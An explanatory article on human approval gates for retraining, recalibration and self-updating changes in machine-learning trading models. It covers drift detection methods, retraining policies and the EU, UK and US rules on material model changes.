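# Human approval of retraining and self-modifying changes in machine-learning trading systems

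## How trading models change after they go live

A trading model is a statistical or machine-learning component whose output helps decide whether, when, at what price or in what size to trade. Banks use these models to quote prices to clients, brokers use them to split large orders into small ones, and funds use them to choose what to hold. Almost all of them change after they go live. Developers rewrite the code, engineers retrain the models on newer data, suppliers change the data they sell, and some systems adjust themselves while they run. Any of these changes can alter what a firm buys and sells within seconds of taking effect.

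An approval gate keeps a changed version of a trading model out of live trading until an authorised person has approved it in writing. It consists of a rule on who must approve which changes, and technical controls that stop an unapproved version from reaching the market.

### One model, from data to order

A hypothetical fund trades 500 European shares with a model that forecasts each share's return over the next hour. The figures are illustrative, and the model is simpler than most real ones.

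Every hour the system collects prices and orders from the exchanges and works out two inputs for each share. One is the share's return over the past hour. The other is the order imbalance: the volume waiting to buy minus the volume waiting to sell, divided by the sum of both. The forecast is a weighted sum:

forecast = a × past return + b × imbalance

The weights a and b are the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. The developers choose the values that minimize the sum of squared forecast errors over two years of past hourly data. A negative a means the fund is betting on rebounds. If a is −0.05, for example, a share that has just fallen 2% and has zero imbalance gets a forecast of +0.10%, or 10 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

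A sizing rule turns the forecast into a position. It ignores forecasts smaller than 4 basis points, because trading costs would cancel the gain. For larger forecasts, it sets a position of €10,000 per basis point, up to €200,000, so a forecast of 10 basis points gives a position of €100,000. If the forecast is negative, the fund takes a short position, selling borrowed shares to profit from a fall. The system subtracts what the fund already holds and sends the difference to the market as a series of smaller orders. Each order first passes through pre-trade controls, which are limits outside the model. For example, they block any single order above €50,000 or any price more than 3% away from the last trade.

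A trading system's policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. Its code, parameters, settings (the 4-basis-point threshold, the €200,000 cap) and whatever information it retains from one hour to the next together determine that policy. The live version is the exact code, parameters and settings that may now influence real orders.

### How the policy can change

The most familiar change is new code. For example, a developer might add a rule that long and short positions in bank shares must be equal. A colleague can compare the old and new programs, read what changed and object to it.

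Retraining fits the parameters again on new data, from scratch or from the existing values, but leaves the code unchanged, so a reviewer has nothing of that sort to read. Suppose the latest two years contained long trends and retraining changes the parameter a to +0.03. The share that fell 2% now gets a forecast of −6 basis points, and the fund goes €60,000 short where it would have bought €100,000. If the whole market drops 2% in an hour, the old version builds up €50 million of long positions across the 500 shares, while the retrained one builds up €30 million of shorts. The pre-trade controls would let both sets of orders through, since each order has an ordinary size and price.

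Smaller shifts can matter as much. If a moves only to −0.015, the forecast shrinks to 3 basis points, which is below the threshold, and the fund stops trading on rebounds of this size. With two parameters, a careful person could at least spot the change of sign. A neural network can have millions, and nobody can tell how it will trade without running it. This is the main reason a gate that covers code but not parameters would miss many important changes.

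Recalibration is a smaller, often automatic adjustment of some parameters to recent data. In the example, a nightly job could estimate how much each share has been fluctuating and scale the €10,000 per basis point inversely, halving it when fluctuations double and doubling it when they halve. This is sensible and usually welcome when markets are volatile, but after several calm months the fund's positions may have doubled without anyone deciding to increase them.

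Changing a setting can also alter how a fund trades, even if the model stays the same. For example, someone can lower the trading threshold from 4 basis points to 2 by editing one character in a configuration file. The fund then trades on many weak forecasts, and trading costs may wipe out the profit.

A new data feed is easier to overlook. Suppose the fund's old supplier counted waiting orders on one exchange, and its new supplier counts them on three. The number called "imbalance" now measures something else, but b still has the value that the developers fitted to the old measure. The code, parameters and settings all match the approved version, yet the model places different orders in the same market conditions. Sometimes a vendor makes such a change, rather than the firm. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the US banking agencies say that data,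 parameter values and complete models from outside vendors are hard to validate because a vendor may not disclose the underlying code, data or method.

Finally, the running system can update itself. A common rule compares each forecast with what happened and nudges the parameter:

new a = old a + step × error × past return

Suppose the market has fallen 2%, the model forecasts a rise of 0.10%, and the shares fall another 0.40%. The error is −0.50%. With a step of 50 (large, to keep the arithmetic visible), a changes by 50 × (−0.005) × (−0.02) = +0.005, from −0.05 to −0.045. A dozen identical hours in a row would carry it past zero, and the model would then forecast further falls where it used to forecast rebounds. Twelve such hours would be a crash, but the same change happens more slowly in milder markets. An update like this is a self-modifying change when the running system makes it and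 no person starts it. With retraining, a person can step in after the new parameters are produced and before they are loaded, but a self-updating system has no such pause unless its designers build one.

### Data drift and concept drift

Firms retrain mostly because of drift, a change over time that can make a model perform worse. In data drift, the distribution of the model's inputs changes. In concept drift, the distribution of returns that follow the same inputs changes.

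March 2020 was an extreme case of data drift. The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for US shares, closed at a record 82.69 on 16 March. A model fitted on the two calm years before would have faced hourly price moves of a size almost absent from its training data. The 500-share model would still have multiplied each move by the same coefficient. For a share down 5% in an hour, it forecasts a rebound of 25 basis points and goes straight to the €200,000 cap. Large falls may rebound in the same proportion as small ones, but the training data contains almost no evidence either way.

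The standard case of concept drift is August 2007. Many quantitative funds in the United States bought shares that had recently lagged and sold short those that had recently done well, because such gaps had long tended to close. From August 7 to 9 the gaps widened instead, and the funds lost heavily. The usual explanation is that one or more large funds were selling off similar portfolios in a hurry. The broad market rose on the first two of those days, so someone watching only the index would have noticed little wrong. Much of the old pattern returned on the 10th. A model hastily retrained on the three bad days could have reversed its bets just before the recovery. This is one reason to investigate an alarm before deciding whether to retrain.

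Shifts in a model's inputs often occur together with changes in how those inputs relate to outcomes, as probably happened in 2020. A firm can notice a shift in inputs sooner, because statistical tests can detect it as the data come in. A changed relation shows up only once the outcomes are known, and hourly returns are so noisy that a few bad hours are weak evidence of one.

### From alarm to release

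Suppose monitoring shows that forecast errors have stayed above their limit for ten days. The first step is to find the cause, because a broken data feed can look just like drift, and retraining on broken data makes matters worse. If the deterioration is real, retraining is one of several options. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies list adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment for a model whose performance departs meaningfully from expectations. Elsewhere in the same text, they add overlays, which are corrections that people apply to a model's output. The fund could also reduce its positions temporarily or switch the model off.

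If the fund does retrain, the result is a candidate, a changed version proposed to replace the live one. The developers should freeze it at this point and record its code, parameters and settings together, because test results apply only to the version tested. The agencies mention out-of-sample testing, on data not used to fit the model, and out-of-time testing, on data from a different period. A trading system also needs conformance tests, which check that it works properly with the exchange's systems; simulations of stressed markets, real or imagined; and a shadow run, which feeds the candidate live data and records its decisions without sending its orders. People independent of the developers validate the model by checking that it works as intended and within its limits.

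Testing is uneven across trading firms, at least in the United Kingdom. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in UK markets, reviewed ten proprietary trading firms, whose entire business is trading with their own money. Mondaq's *FCA Findings Following UK Review Of Algorithmic Trading Controls* reports that some ran frequent simulations with historical and theoretical stress scenarios, while others had no comprehensive testing policy or tested too narrow a range of market conditions. Ten firms cannot represent the whole industry.

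Human approval comes after testing and validation and before the candidate model's first real order. Approving only the plan to retrain is too early because the new parameters do not exist yet, and approving after release is too late because the model has already traded. The FCA found that firms generally release new algorithms in phases, with senior approval and pilot trades. Pilot trades use real money, so approval should come before them, and a cautious firm may want a second approval before the candidate trades at full size. After release, the firm starts monitoring the new version and keeps the earlier approved version available for a rollback.

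Not every change needs to go through this process individually. The fund could cover the nightly recalibration with a standing approval, which is advance written approval of a class of future changes within stated limits. For example, the job could be allowed to set the amount per basis point anywhere between €5,000 and €15,000, and a person would have to approve anything outside that range.

In the EU, firms must take that path for material changes. Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* describes a requirement to test and validate each strategy before deployment and again after any material change. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* describes the term as covering any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance posture. Firms must also timestamp, approve and record such changes. Retraining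 that changes a from −0.05 to +0.03 clearly falls within that wording, but it is harder to say which smaller changes do.

A person can review changes to a model more carefully than its individual orders. The 500-share model makes up to 4,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, about one every seven seconds, and a person who had to confirm each one would soon approve them without reading. The same fund may retrain the model four times a year, so someone can spend days on the evidence each time. The decision then applies to every order until the next version. Human involvement in the trading does not exempt a system from the EU rules. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's reading of the same briefing, explains that trading is still algorithmic if an algorithm determines the parameters of the orders, even when people control the trading process and its risks.

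A kill switch cancels open orders and stops new ones when the live version goes wrong. Whoever presses it only has to decide that trading must stop and does not need to evaluate the model. The switch cannot prevent a bad candidate from going live, and it leaves the fund holding any positions the candidate has built.

### The rule texts and their force

Five texts matter most for a firm that runs such models in the EU, the UK or the US, and only the first is law.

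- RTS 6, formally Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets. It binds them directly. The UK carried it into domestic law, where it sits beside chapter MAR 7A of the FCA's Handbook, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes.
- The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, published its briefing on algorithmic trading on 26 February 2026. ESMA (2026) calls it a non-binding tool to help national authorities supervise firms alike on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, with some considerations on artificial intelligence.
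- SS1/23 is a supervisory statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's arm for the soundness of banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) took effect on 17 May 2024 and sets expectations for UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate regulatory capital with their own models.
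- The Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, issued a Statement of Good Practice on models in electronic trading algorithms in April 2024. It is voluntary, and FMSB presents it as a supplement to supervisory guidance, for firms that want to fit their model controls to trading algorithms.
- SR 26-2 is the US guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve issued on 17 April 2026 with two other banking agencies, the OCC and the FDIC, to replace SR 11-7 of 2011. The agencies expect it to matter most to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, and it sets no enforceable standards.

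The Federal Reserve's text rules out supervisory criticism for non-compliance with the guidance, but a footnote still allows action over violations of law or unsafe and unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) qualifies the assurance by saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. A bank that drops its model approvals because the guidance is optional would therefore have only limited protection from supervisory action.

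The texts also cover different parts of the same system. MiFID II applies where a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, but not to pure routing or post-trade processing, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026). The 500-share fund's forecast, sizing rule and order-splitter therefore all count. The US agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and they exclude rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The forecast is a model under that definition, but the €200,000 cap probably is not, so a US bank that required approval only for changes to its "models" could let someone raise the cap without a signature.

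SS1/23 covers only firms with permission to use internal capital models, but within those firms its principles apply to every type of model that informs business decisions, including models from vendors. It therefore covers a share-trading model at such a bank but not an identical model at a hedge fund.

More recent UK proposals would not change the substance of what RTS 6 requires for model changes. The FCA's review of the ten trading firms, published on 21 August 2025, added no rules. Its consultation CP26/34 would delete short-selling flags from the record-keeping requirements in the UK version of 2017/589, according to the National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*. Comments are due by 6 November 2026, and the new reporting regime would start on 3 April 2028. Another consultation would move parts of RTS 1 and RTS 7 into the FCA's Handbook and revoke RTS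 8. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* does not list RTS 6 among the standards affected.

The only later US text is a framework that the OCC, which supervises national banks, issued to its examiners on 4 November 2026. It covers artificial intelligence, which the federal government now calls "Super Intelligence". Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes it as a resource for examiners that sets no enforceable standards. The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance, SR 26-2, leaves out. For other models, OCC (2026) refers examiners back to that guidance, so the treatment of a forecasting model like the one in the example does not change. The April guidance may still be revised. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), when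 the agencies issued it they also planned to request information on model risk and on banks' use of AI.

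## Detecting drift and deciding to retrain

Firms detect drift by comparing a model's recent inputs with its training data and by tracking its forecast errors. Both methods produce alarms, and an automated pipeline can go straight from an alarm to retraining the model and deploying the new version. This combines three separate judgements: that something has changed, that retraining would help, and that the retrained model should trade.

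### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where it is the most common measure of input drift. The firm divides the training data into bins and compares the share of recent observations in each bin with the expected share:

PSI = sum over all bins of (observed − expected) × ln(observed / expected)

Suppose the 500-share fund sorts past hourly returns into four bins that each held 25% of the training data. The same bins held 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% of last week's data.

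| Bin | Expected | Observed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest returns | 25% | 15% | −0.10 × ln 0.60 = 0.051 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | −0.05 × ln 0.80 = 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.05 × ln 1.20 = 0.009 |
| Highest returns | 25% | 35% | 0.10 × ln 1.40 = 0.034 |
| Total | | | 0.105 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 calls for no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. The fund's PSI is just above 0.10. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 text by Lewis, who gave them in an example without basing them on any statistical hypothesis. They therefore have no known false-alarm rate, and some firms choose others, such as the 0.20 and 0.50 used for one equity model discussed below.

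The custom ignores the index's known statistical distribution. If nothing has changed and the observations are independent, PSI multiplied by the number of observations approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins. For four bins, the 1% critical value is 11.3, so a PSI of 0.105 is significant with about 110 observations or more. With 50 observations, chance alone produces a value at least that high about 15% of the time. With 4,000, a full day of returns for the fund, even 0.003 would be significant, although a shift that small hardly matters. But those returns are far from independent, because shares rise and fall together, so the fund can't take the right critical value from a chi-square table.

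Potgieter and colleagues simulated the problem with a million datasets for each setting. With ten equal bins and no change in the population, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of cases with 50 observations and in fewer than 1% with 100. They also object that PSI almost never reaches 0.25 in samples of 500 when the true PSI is 0.10. This second objection is weaker, since an accurate estimate of 0.10 should stay below 0.25.

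PSI also misses any movement inside a bin. A 1% fall and an 8% fall both land in the fund's lowest bin, so falls could become much deeper without changing the index. PSI also measures one input at a time, so it misses changes in how inputs move together. If a bin is empty, the usual formula makes the index infinite, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) points out. The version that Potgieter and colleagues use drops the empty bin, and so may leave out the largest shift.

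### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every value, it compares the share of recent observations at or below that value with the corresponding share of training observations. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares.

In the fund's example, the cumulative shares at the bin edges are 15%, 35% and 65%, compared with 25%, 50% and 75% in the training data. The largest gap is 15 percentage points, though the raw data might show a slightly larger one between the edges. With 500 independent observations and a fixed reference distribution, the 1% critical value for continuous data is about 7 points, so the test would clearly detect a change. For binned data, the correct critical value depends on the reference distribution.

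The test is weak in the tails. If hourly falls of more than 5% rose twentyfold, from 0.1% of observations to 2%, the gap there would be only 1.9 percentage points. The test could easily miss this change, even though the fund's model goes straight to its €200,000 cap in those hours.

### Concept drift while inputs look normal

If falling shares stop rebounding and keep falling, but the model's inputs, returns and order imbalances, have the same distribution as before, PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic stay low. The distribution of the model's forecasts also stays the same, because the model computes them from those inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves that when the joint distribution of the inputs is unchanged, no monitor that uses only the inputs and a fixed model's scores can detect the change better than chance.

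How often this happens in markets is harder to establish. Sanderink simulated a model that ranks up to 100 US shares with exposure to artificial intelligence, using data from 2016 to 2025, and found 39 occasions when its ranking ability broke down. In 23 of them (59%), a combined measure of drift in inputs, scores and correlations had not risen above its normal level in the 20 trading days before. Sanderink warns of some circularity, because the drift measure determined which breakdowns counted as coming without warning. A different measure might have risen before some of them.

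Detecting this kind of drift requires outcomes. A sequential detector checks them as they arrive. One of the best known is ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007. *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics* (2016) describes its basic form, which for a trading model could work like this:

1. When an outcome arrives, record 1 if the forecast had the wrong sign and 0 if it had the right one, and add the result to a window of earlier results.
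2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at every possible point in turn.
3. Compare the error rates of the two parts.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold at any split, signal drift and discard the older part. Otherwise keep everything and wait for the next outcome.

In the original version, the threshold is √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where n is the number of results in the window, δ is the tolerated probability of a false alarm, and m is the product of the sizes of the two parts divided by their sum. With δ = 0.002 and two parts of 250 results each, the threshold is 23.5 percentage points. A threshold that high is adequate for detecting that an image classifier has failed, but trading models work with much thinner margins. A model may be profitable if it is wrong 48% of the time, but probably not if it is wrong 51% of the time. ADWIN would need about 40,000 results to detect that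 change. The fund would collect those in ten trading days, five before the change and five after, again assuming independent forecasts.

Sanderink got earlier warnings by checking forecasts before their outcomes were complete. The model ranked stocks by their expected returns over 20 days, and the monitor compared those rankings with returns over the first five. It added up the shortfalls and raised an alarm when the total crossed a limit, a method called CUSUM. It caught only 10 of the 21 unannounced breakdowns in the development data, but a monitor that waited the full 20 days caught 5 with the same false-alarm budget. When both caught a breakdown, the faster monitor typically did so 25 trading days earlier.

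### False alarms

If a firm tests 200 independent inputs daily at the 1% level and none has changed, it will average 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or about 500 in a year of 250 trading days. It will get at least one on 87% of days (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), so if any alarm starts a retraining run, the firm will retrain almost every day without cause. Real inputs are correlated, so the average is still two a day but the alarms cluster, and quiet weeks alternate with days when dozens of inputs seem to have shifted at once.

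The simplest correction is to divide the 1% by the number of inputs. Each test then runs at the 0.005% level, and the firm gets a false alarm on about 1% of days, but it misses more small, real shifts. The firm can also start by deciding how many false alarms it will accept. *Scale or speed?* (2026), a study of volatility forecasts, set limits of between 0.5 and 5 false alarms per 1,000 observations. It chose the detectors' settings on validation data and then counted the alarms on separate test data, because a threshold nearly always produces fewer alarms on the data used to tune it. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) does the same with simulated trading data.

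A drift alarm can be statistically correct without the model's performance declining. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to 428 inputs from a set of 590,000 card and online payments, to check whether the data suited a study of fraud models. At a significance level of 0.1%, the test flagged 190 inputs, where fewer than one would be expected by chance, yet the model's performance showed no consistent decline. ADWIN did no better on the same data. Because fraud is rare, the errors fluctuated so much that false alarms used up the retraining budget in 51 of 54 configurations.

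### When retraining is the wrong answer

A broken feed is the clearest case. Suppose the fund's imbalance feed has been repeating stale values, so that half the values in the training data are unrelated to the current order book. Retraining would shrink the parameter b to about half its proper size, because stale values vary as much as real ones but predict nothing. Forecast errors would fall a little, so the retraining would look successful. Once someone repaired the feed, the model would underreact to a working signal.

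A temporary market shock distorts a retrained model because least squares weights each observation by the square of its input. An hour in which shares move 5% counts a hundred times as much as one in which they move 0.5%. If one week in a two-year sample has moves ten times the usual size, that week influences the parameter a about as much as the other 103 weeks combined, and the retrained model largely reflects that week.

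Sanderink's log of a later paper-trading period, with simulated orders on current data, includes such a shock, a broad US tariff announcement on 2 April 2026. In the following week, the correlation between the model's rankings and actual returns was −0.60, so the ranking was close to reversed. A third version of the model lasted one day in a shadow run, and its log entry mentions a bug that left two inputs blank. The fourth version, whose training data included the start of the episode, took over on 7 April. On 20 April the two-week average of the correlation was still −0.36. An automatic rule that cut positions to about 15% of their normal size was cruder than retraining but probably more effective. This was one episode, and Sanderink draws no conclusions about performance from it.

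A signal is crowded when many funds trade on it. Their trades remove the profit, and if they all sell at once, the signal can reverse for a few days, as in August 2007. Retraining only fits the model to past prices, so it can't reveal how much of the same portfolio other funds hold, which is not among the model's inputs. Reducing positions or dropping the signal would address crowding more directly.

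FMSB's Statement of Good Practice gives an example of a firm that skipped this diagnosis. "Firm B" set its monitoring thresholds on model accuracy, and a market dislocation tripped them. The event caused no material loss of revenue, harm to customers or market impact, and stayed within the firm's risk appetite. The firm reviewed only the model's accuracy and concluded that it should rebuild the model. FMSB judges this inconsistent with good practice because the firm did not consider whether the model was likely to cause material harm in future or whether the rebuild was worth its cost. FMSB wants firms to ask, among other things, whether market conditions, rather than a fault in the model, tripped the threshold, and whether the threshold is still appropriate.

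This is sound advice about rebuilding, but ignoring accuracy until the firm loses money would be risky. In Sanderink's simulation, the ranking model's forecasting ability over 90 days fell to about zero in 2024, while the simulated portfolio kept making strong returns. A firm that investigated only losses would have noticed the decline late. It seems better to investigate whenever an accuracy alarm goes off, but to rebuild only when there is evidence of likely harm.

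### Schedules, triggers and no retraining

Dasari's main experiment compared four policies: retraining on a fixed schedule, retraining when the recent error rate passed a threshold, retraining when ADWIN signalled drift, and never retraining. The 3,933 runs used a simple linear classifier on synthetic data, network-intrusion data and LendingClub loans. Each of the three retraining policies could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The model stayed frozen between retrainings in half of the design, and also made a small update after every observation in the other half. The table gives average accuracy after the drift began.

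| Policy | Synthetic, frozen | Loans, frozen | Loans, updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 65.8% | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Error threshold | 61.1% | 66.7% | 71.3% |
| ADWIN | 58.1% | 69.2% | 70.4% |
| No retraining | 50.5% | 48.9% | 71.5% |

For frozen models, retraining clearly helped, and the plain schedule did best. The error threshold used 66–77% of its budget on noise before the drift started, and ADWIN often missed gradual drift. For models that kept updating themselves, retraining made no practical difference.

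These results might favor scheduled retraining more than a trading firm's experience would. A firm whose trigger has fired too often can usually pay for another run, whereas Dasari's policies had a hard cap. The experiment also revealed each outcome immediately, while a real lender waits months or years to learn whether a borrower defaults. The loan results come from only three pairings of years, with artificial drift added.

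Other studies favour triggers. In the simulations of *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), a tuned trigger beat a tuned calendar in all 72 scenarios that involved drift, with costs about a third lower on average. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) found that models forecasting computing capacity were more accurate with a drift detector than with a monthly schedule, and needed about half as many retrainings. The kind of drift seems to matter a great deal. In *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026), a trigger came close to the accuracy of daily retraining on financial data with a small fraction of the retraining runs, but it did much worse on heart recordings, where the relation between inputs and labels had drifted. Sanderink's theorem describes the same weakness.

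Adjustments other than retraining are also worth testing. In a drift experiment in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an automatic retraining loop reacted late when drift was making the model worse, and policies that changed only the decision threshold did best. The fund could similarly raise its 4-basis-point trading threshold, so that it trades only on its strongest forecasts.

There is less evidence from actual markets, and it suggests modest gains at best. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) tested weekly and monthly retraining of models that bid in the German market for standby electricity. Revenue hardly changed, and for some models it fell. But the test period was only a seventh of the data, so retraining could add little new data.

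The most relevant study for an approval gate is by Dutta (2026), in *Train Often, Deploy Selectively*, who replayed 48 weeks of crypto futures data from August 2025 to July 2026. The models forecast whether a price would rise, fall or stay roughly flat over the next five minutes. Dutta compared four policies:

- replace the live version with each scheduled candidate at once
- wait a week, then replace it regardless
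- never refit the whole model, but keep making small updates as outcomes arrive
- run each candidate beside the live version for a week, and switch only if its forecasts were better by a set margin

The selective policy did best and accepted only 114 of 528 candidates. Its log loss, a measure of error for probability forecasts, was 0.147% lower than that of immediate replacement and 0.043% lower than that of small updates with no full retraining. These figures imply that automatically replacing the model after each scheduled retraining produced a log loss about 0.10% higher than not fully retraining it at all.

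The differences are tiny, partly because five-minute forecasts barely beat guessing. Assigning equal odds to all three outcomes would give a loss of about 1.099, and the selective policy's loss was about 1.063. Its gain over immediate replacement is about 4% of that difference, and Dutta does not claim that the gain would exceed trading costs. The policies differed much more in a stress test with a badly suited neural network. Both automatic policies pushed the loss above 12, while the selective one rejected 236 of 240 candidates and stayed at 1.07. The selection rule was itself automatic, so the study supports checking candidates before release but cannot show that people would choose as well.

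### Does starting a retraining run need approval?

A retraining run usually does not need human approval, because it only produces a candidate model, and a candidate that cannot send orders does not change what the firm trades. The EU requirement to test and validate applies at deployment and after material changes, and saving new parameters on a research server is neither. Requiring a signature for every run would also discourage useful work, such as preparing a candidate after an alarm while people are still looking for the cause, even if they end up discarding it.

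A record of every run is still worth keeping, because retraining many times makes a lucky result more likely. Suppose a team trains 20 candidates with no real forecasting skill, and each has a 5% chance of passing a historical test by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An approver who hears only about the candidate that passed will take it for a good model. The log should therefore include the failed runs, along with what started each run and which data it used.

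The choice of training data deserves more attention than the decision to retrain. After a shock like that of April 2026, someone has to decide whether to include those weeks in the training data, and this may affect the candidate model more than anything else in the run. If the team chooses after seeing the results, it will tend to pick the period that makes the candidate look best. A short note written beforehand, stating the suspected cause of the drift and the data to use, would prevent this without delaying the run.

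All of this assumes that training and release are separate steps. In a pipeline that loads new parameters as soon as training finishes, whoever starts a run also releases the result, so the run would need approval. It is better to split the pipeline, so that runs can start without approval but don't load new parameters into the live system.

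## Which changes are material enough to need approval

After each retraining run, the firm has to decide whether releasing the new model needs a new approval. A fund that recalibrates every night can't ask for a signature each time, because the approver would face about 250 requests a year, nearly all trivial. But if the firm exempts too much, the live model may trade very differently from the version that someone approved. Supervisors and industry bodies set the threshold at "material" changes, but they don't all mean the same thing by the word, and none of them defines it numerically.

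### ESMA's definition

ESMA defines a material change as a modification that may alter behaviour, risk profile or compliance posture. In the 500-share fund, the retraining that reverses the sign of *a* alters behaviour. Doubling the position per basis point alters the risk profile, because the fund still buys and sells the same shares but can lose twice as much. Compliance posture means how well the firm meets its legal duties. For example, an order-splitting model might start to place and cancel large numbers of orders after retraining, which could look like market manipulation even if the fund's positions hardly changed.

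ESMA must consider some recalibrations immaterial, because it warns firms that a series of small ones could accumulate into a material change. Read literally, though, its definition covers every recalibration, since almost any new parameter value will eventually change some order. ESMA leaves firms to set the threshold.

National supervisors seem to accept this. The AFM, the Dutch markets supervisor, tells firms in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) to apply a consistent definition of a material change, but doesn't supply one. It also planned to request validation reports from a number of investment firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026, so some Dutch firms should expect questions about the definition they use.

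### What is law and what is good practice

ESMA presents legal duties alongside recommendations. The duties to test, approve and record material changes come from RTS 6, which is binding. Article 11, for example, requires a person designated by senior management to review a material change before it goes ahead. RTS 6 uses the terms "material changes" and "substantial updates" without defining either. ESMA's definition treats them as the same thing, but it is non-binding guidance.

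The list of change types has an even weaker status. ESMA introduces it by saying that it would be good practice to "consider retesting" when such changes occur, and adds that the list is not exhaustive.

| Change type | ESMA's examples | In the 500-share fund |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity | Requiring equal long and short positions in bank shares |
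| Execution behaviour | Order types, order splitting, routing | Splitting orders into fewer, larger pieces |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Running the same model on US shares |
| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill-switch logic, alert triggers | Raising the €50,000 limit on a single order |
| External dependencies | New providers or data feeds, changes to trading systems or access | Measuring imbalance on three exchanges instead of one |
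| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components | Refitting a and b on the latest two years |

Retraining is on the list, but not every retraining is material. A firm that refits its model and finds that it trades almost exactly as before can probably release it without a full retest and break no rule, but releasing the candidate with a = +0.03 without one probably does break a rule. The list works best as a set of prompts, with the firm deciding whether each change that fits a row meets the definition and writing down why if it decides not.

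A firm that starts its approval process only when a file changes in its model store would miss some changes in the rows for scope and external dependencies, such as the move to US shares and the new imbalance feed. ESMA also expects risk management and compliance staff to take part in any change to a hard limit, one that blocks an order outright, and expects firms to prevent traders from overriding such a limit on their own.

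### A test based on method

FMSB deals with a narrower question than ESMA does: whether a changed model needs independent validation, and how much. Its Good Practice Statement 8 gives firms three things to consider:

- how material the change in methodology is
- the model's risk tier, a grade that reflects how much harm the model could do
- how far the change affects the model's inherent risk

Inherent risk is the risk of using the model with only the controls built into its own logic. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all other controls, such as pre-trade limits, are applied. Firms should consider both when they assign a tier. Under the commentary, firms may also consider how effective their existing controls are. If the controls are robust, a firm may judge that a change can wait for the next periodic validation. FMSB's example is a simple change to functional logic that could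 not significantly harm performance monitoring.

The two approaches can treat the fund's retraining very differently. The retraining used new data but kept the same code and the same method, least squares. The fund now bets against falling shares that it used to buy, which is clearly a material change under ESMA's definition. Under Statement 8, however, the methodology has not changed. The model's purpose, complexity and controls are also the same, so its tier stays the same and its inherent risk seems to as well. A firm could therefore conclude in good faith that validation can wait.

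This reading of inherent risk may be too narrow. A model that sells into a falling market can do different damage from one that buys, and FMSB tells firms to consider a model's effect on the market when they assign its tier. But that guidance helps only a firm that already knows the model has reversed its bets. The firm would find this out by comparing the decisions of the old and new versions, and none of the three considerations would lead it to do so.

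FMSB's illustration has a similar weakness. "Firm C" changes the model it uses to price a currency after a country unexpectedly lifts its capital controls. The firm considers that the change could be material to the model but would not be a substantial update to the algorithm, and FMSB finds its handling of the change consistent with good practice. This distinction would be difficult to defend to an EU supervisor today, because a change that matters to a pricing model will normally alter the prices the algorithm quotes, and therefore its behaviour. FMSB published its statement almost two years before ESMA's briefing, and says in it that law and regulation take precedence.

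A firm subject to RTS 6 can use both, applying ESMA's definition to decide whether a change needs testing and approval, and FMSB's considerations to decide how thorough the independent validation should be. For example, a retrained model that uses a familiar method may not need a new review of its theory, but someone still has to examine how it now trades.

US banks get less guidance on which changes are material. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) defines materiality for models, not for changes to them. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and its exposure, which a bank can measure by portfolio size. The guidance mentions model changes mainly to say that their frequency and scope are among the factors that affect the timing and nature of validation. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it and monitor its performance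 and the conditions under which it could become material. A recalibration can create those conditions by doubling the model's positions. So a US bank that wants an approval gate has to write its own definition of a material change, and ESMA's is a reasonable place to start.

### Do strong controls justify lighter validation?

FMSB goes further and argues that strong controls around a model can justify less validation of the model itself. In its example, "Firm Z" has an algorithm that streams prices in a heavily traded instrument in which the firm has a large market share. The model's inherent risk is high, but the controls on its prices are robust, so the firm puts it in a low risk tier. The firm mainly checks that the controls work and does little to validate the model's method and accuracy, and FMSB approves of this approach. "Firm A" has a similar model but leaves those controls out of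 its assessment. It validates the method in depth and builds rival models to see whether another approach would be more accurate. FMSB says this may not be a proportionate use of resources.

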